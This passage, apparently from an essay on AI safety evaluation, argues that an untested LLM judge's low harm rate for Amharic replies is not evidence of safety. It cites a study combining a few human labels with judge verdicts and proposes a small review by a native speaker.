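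Those 500 replies are solid evidence of a problem once people confirm them, however many others the judge missed. But when the judge flags very little, the verdicts alone can't show whether the model is safe or the judge can't read the language. Someone with no test results for Amharic knows that the risk is unknown, whereas a reported harm rate of 0.5% looks like a reason to release the system.

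A developer can use an untested judge to search for harm in Amharic, report the confirmed cases, and describe the language as "screened but not validated". However, the developer should not publish the judge's pass rate as a safety score.

Even a few human labels help, so the choice is also rarely between an unvalidated judge and nothing. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human labels with a judge's verdicts on a search-ranking task. This reduced the standard error by 21%, about as much as 18 more human labels would have. The gain could be smaller for rare harms in a language that the judge reads badly. But a qualified Amharic speaker could review 300 replies in ten hours, enough to reveal whether the judge is missing harm in several percent of the replies it passes.
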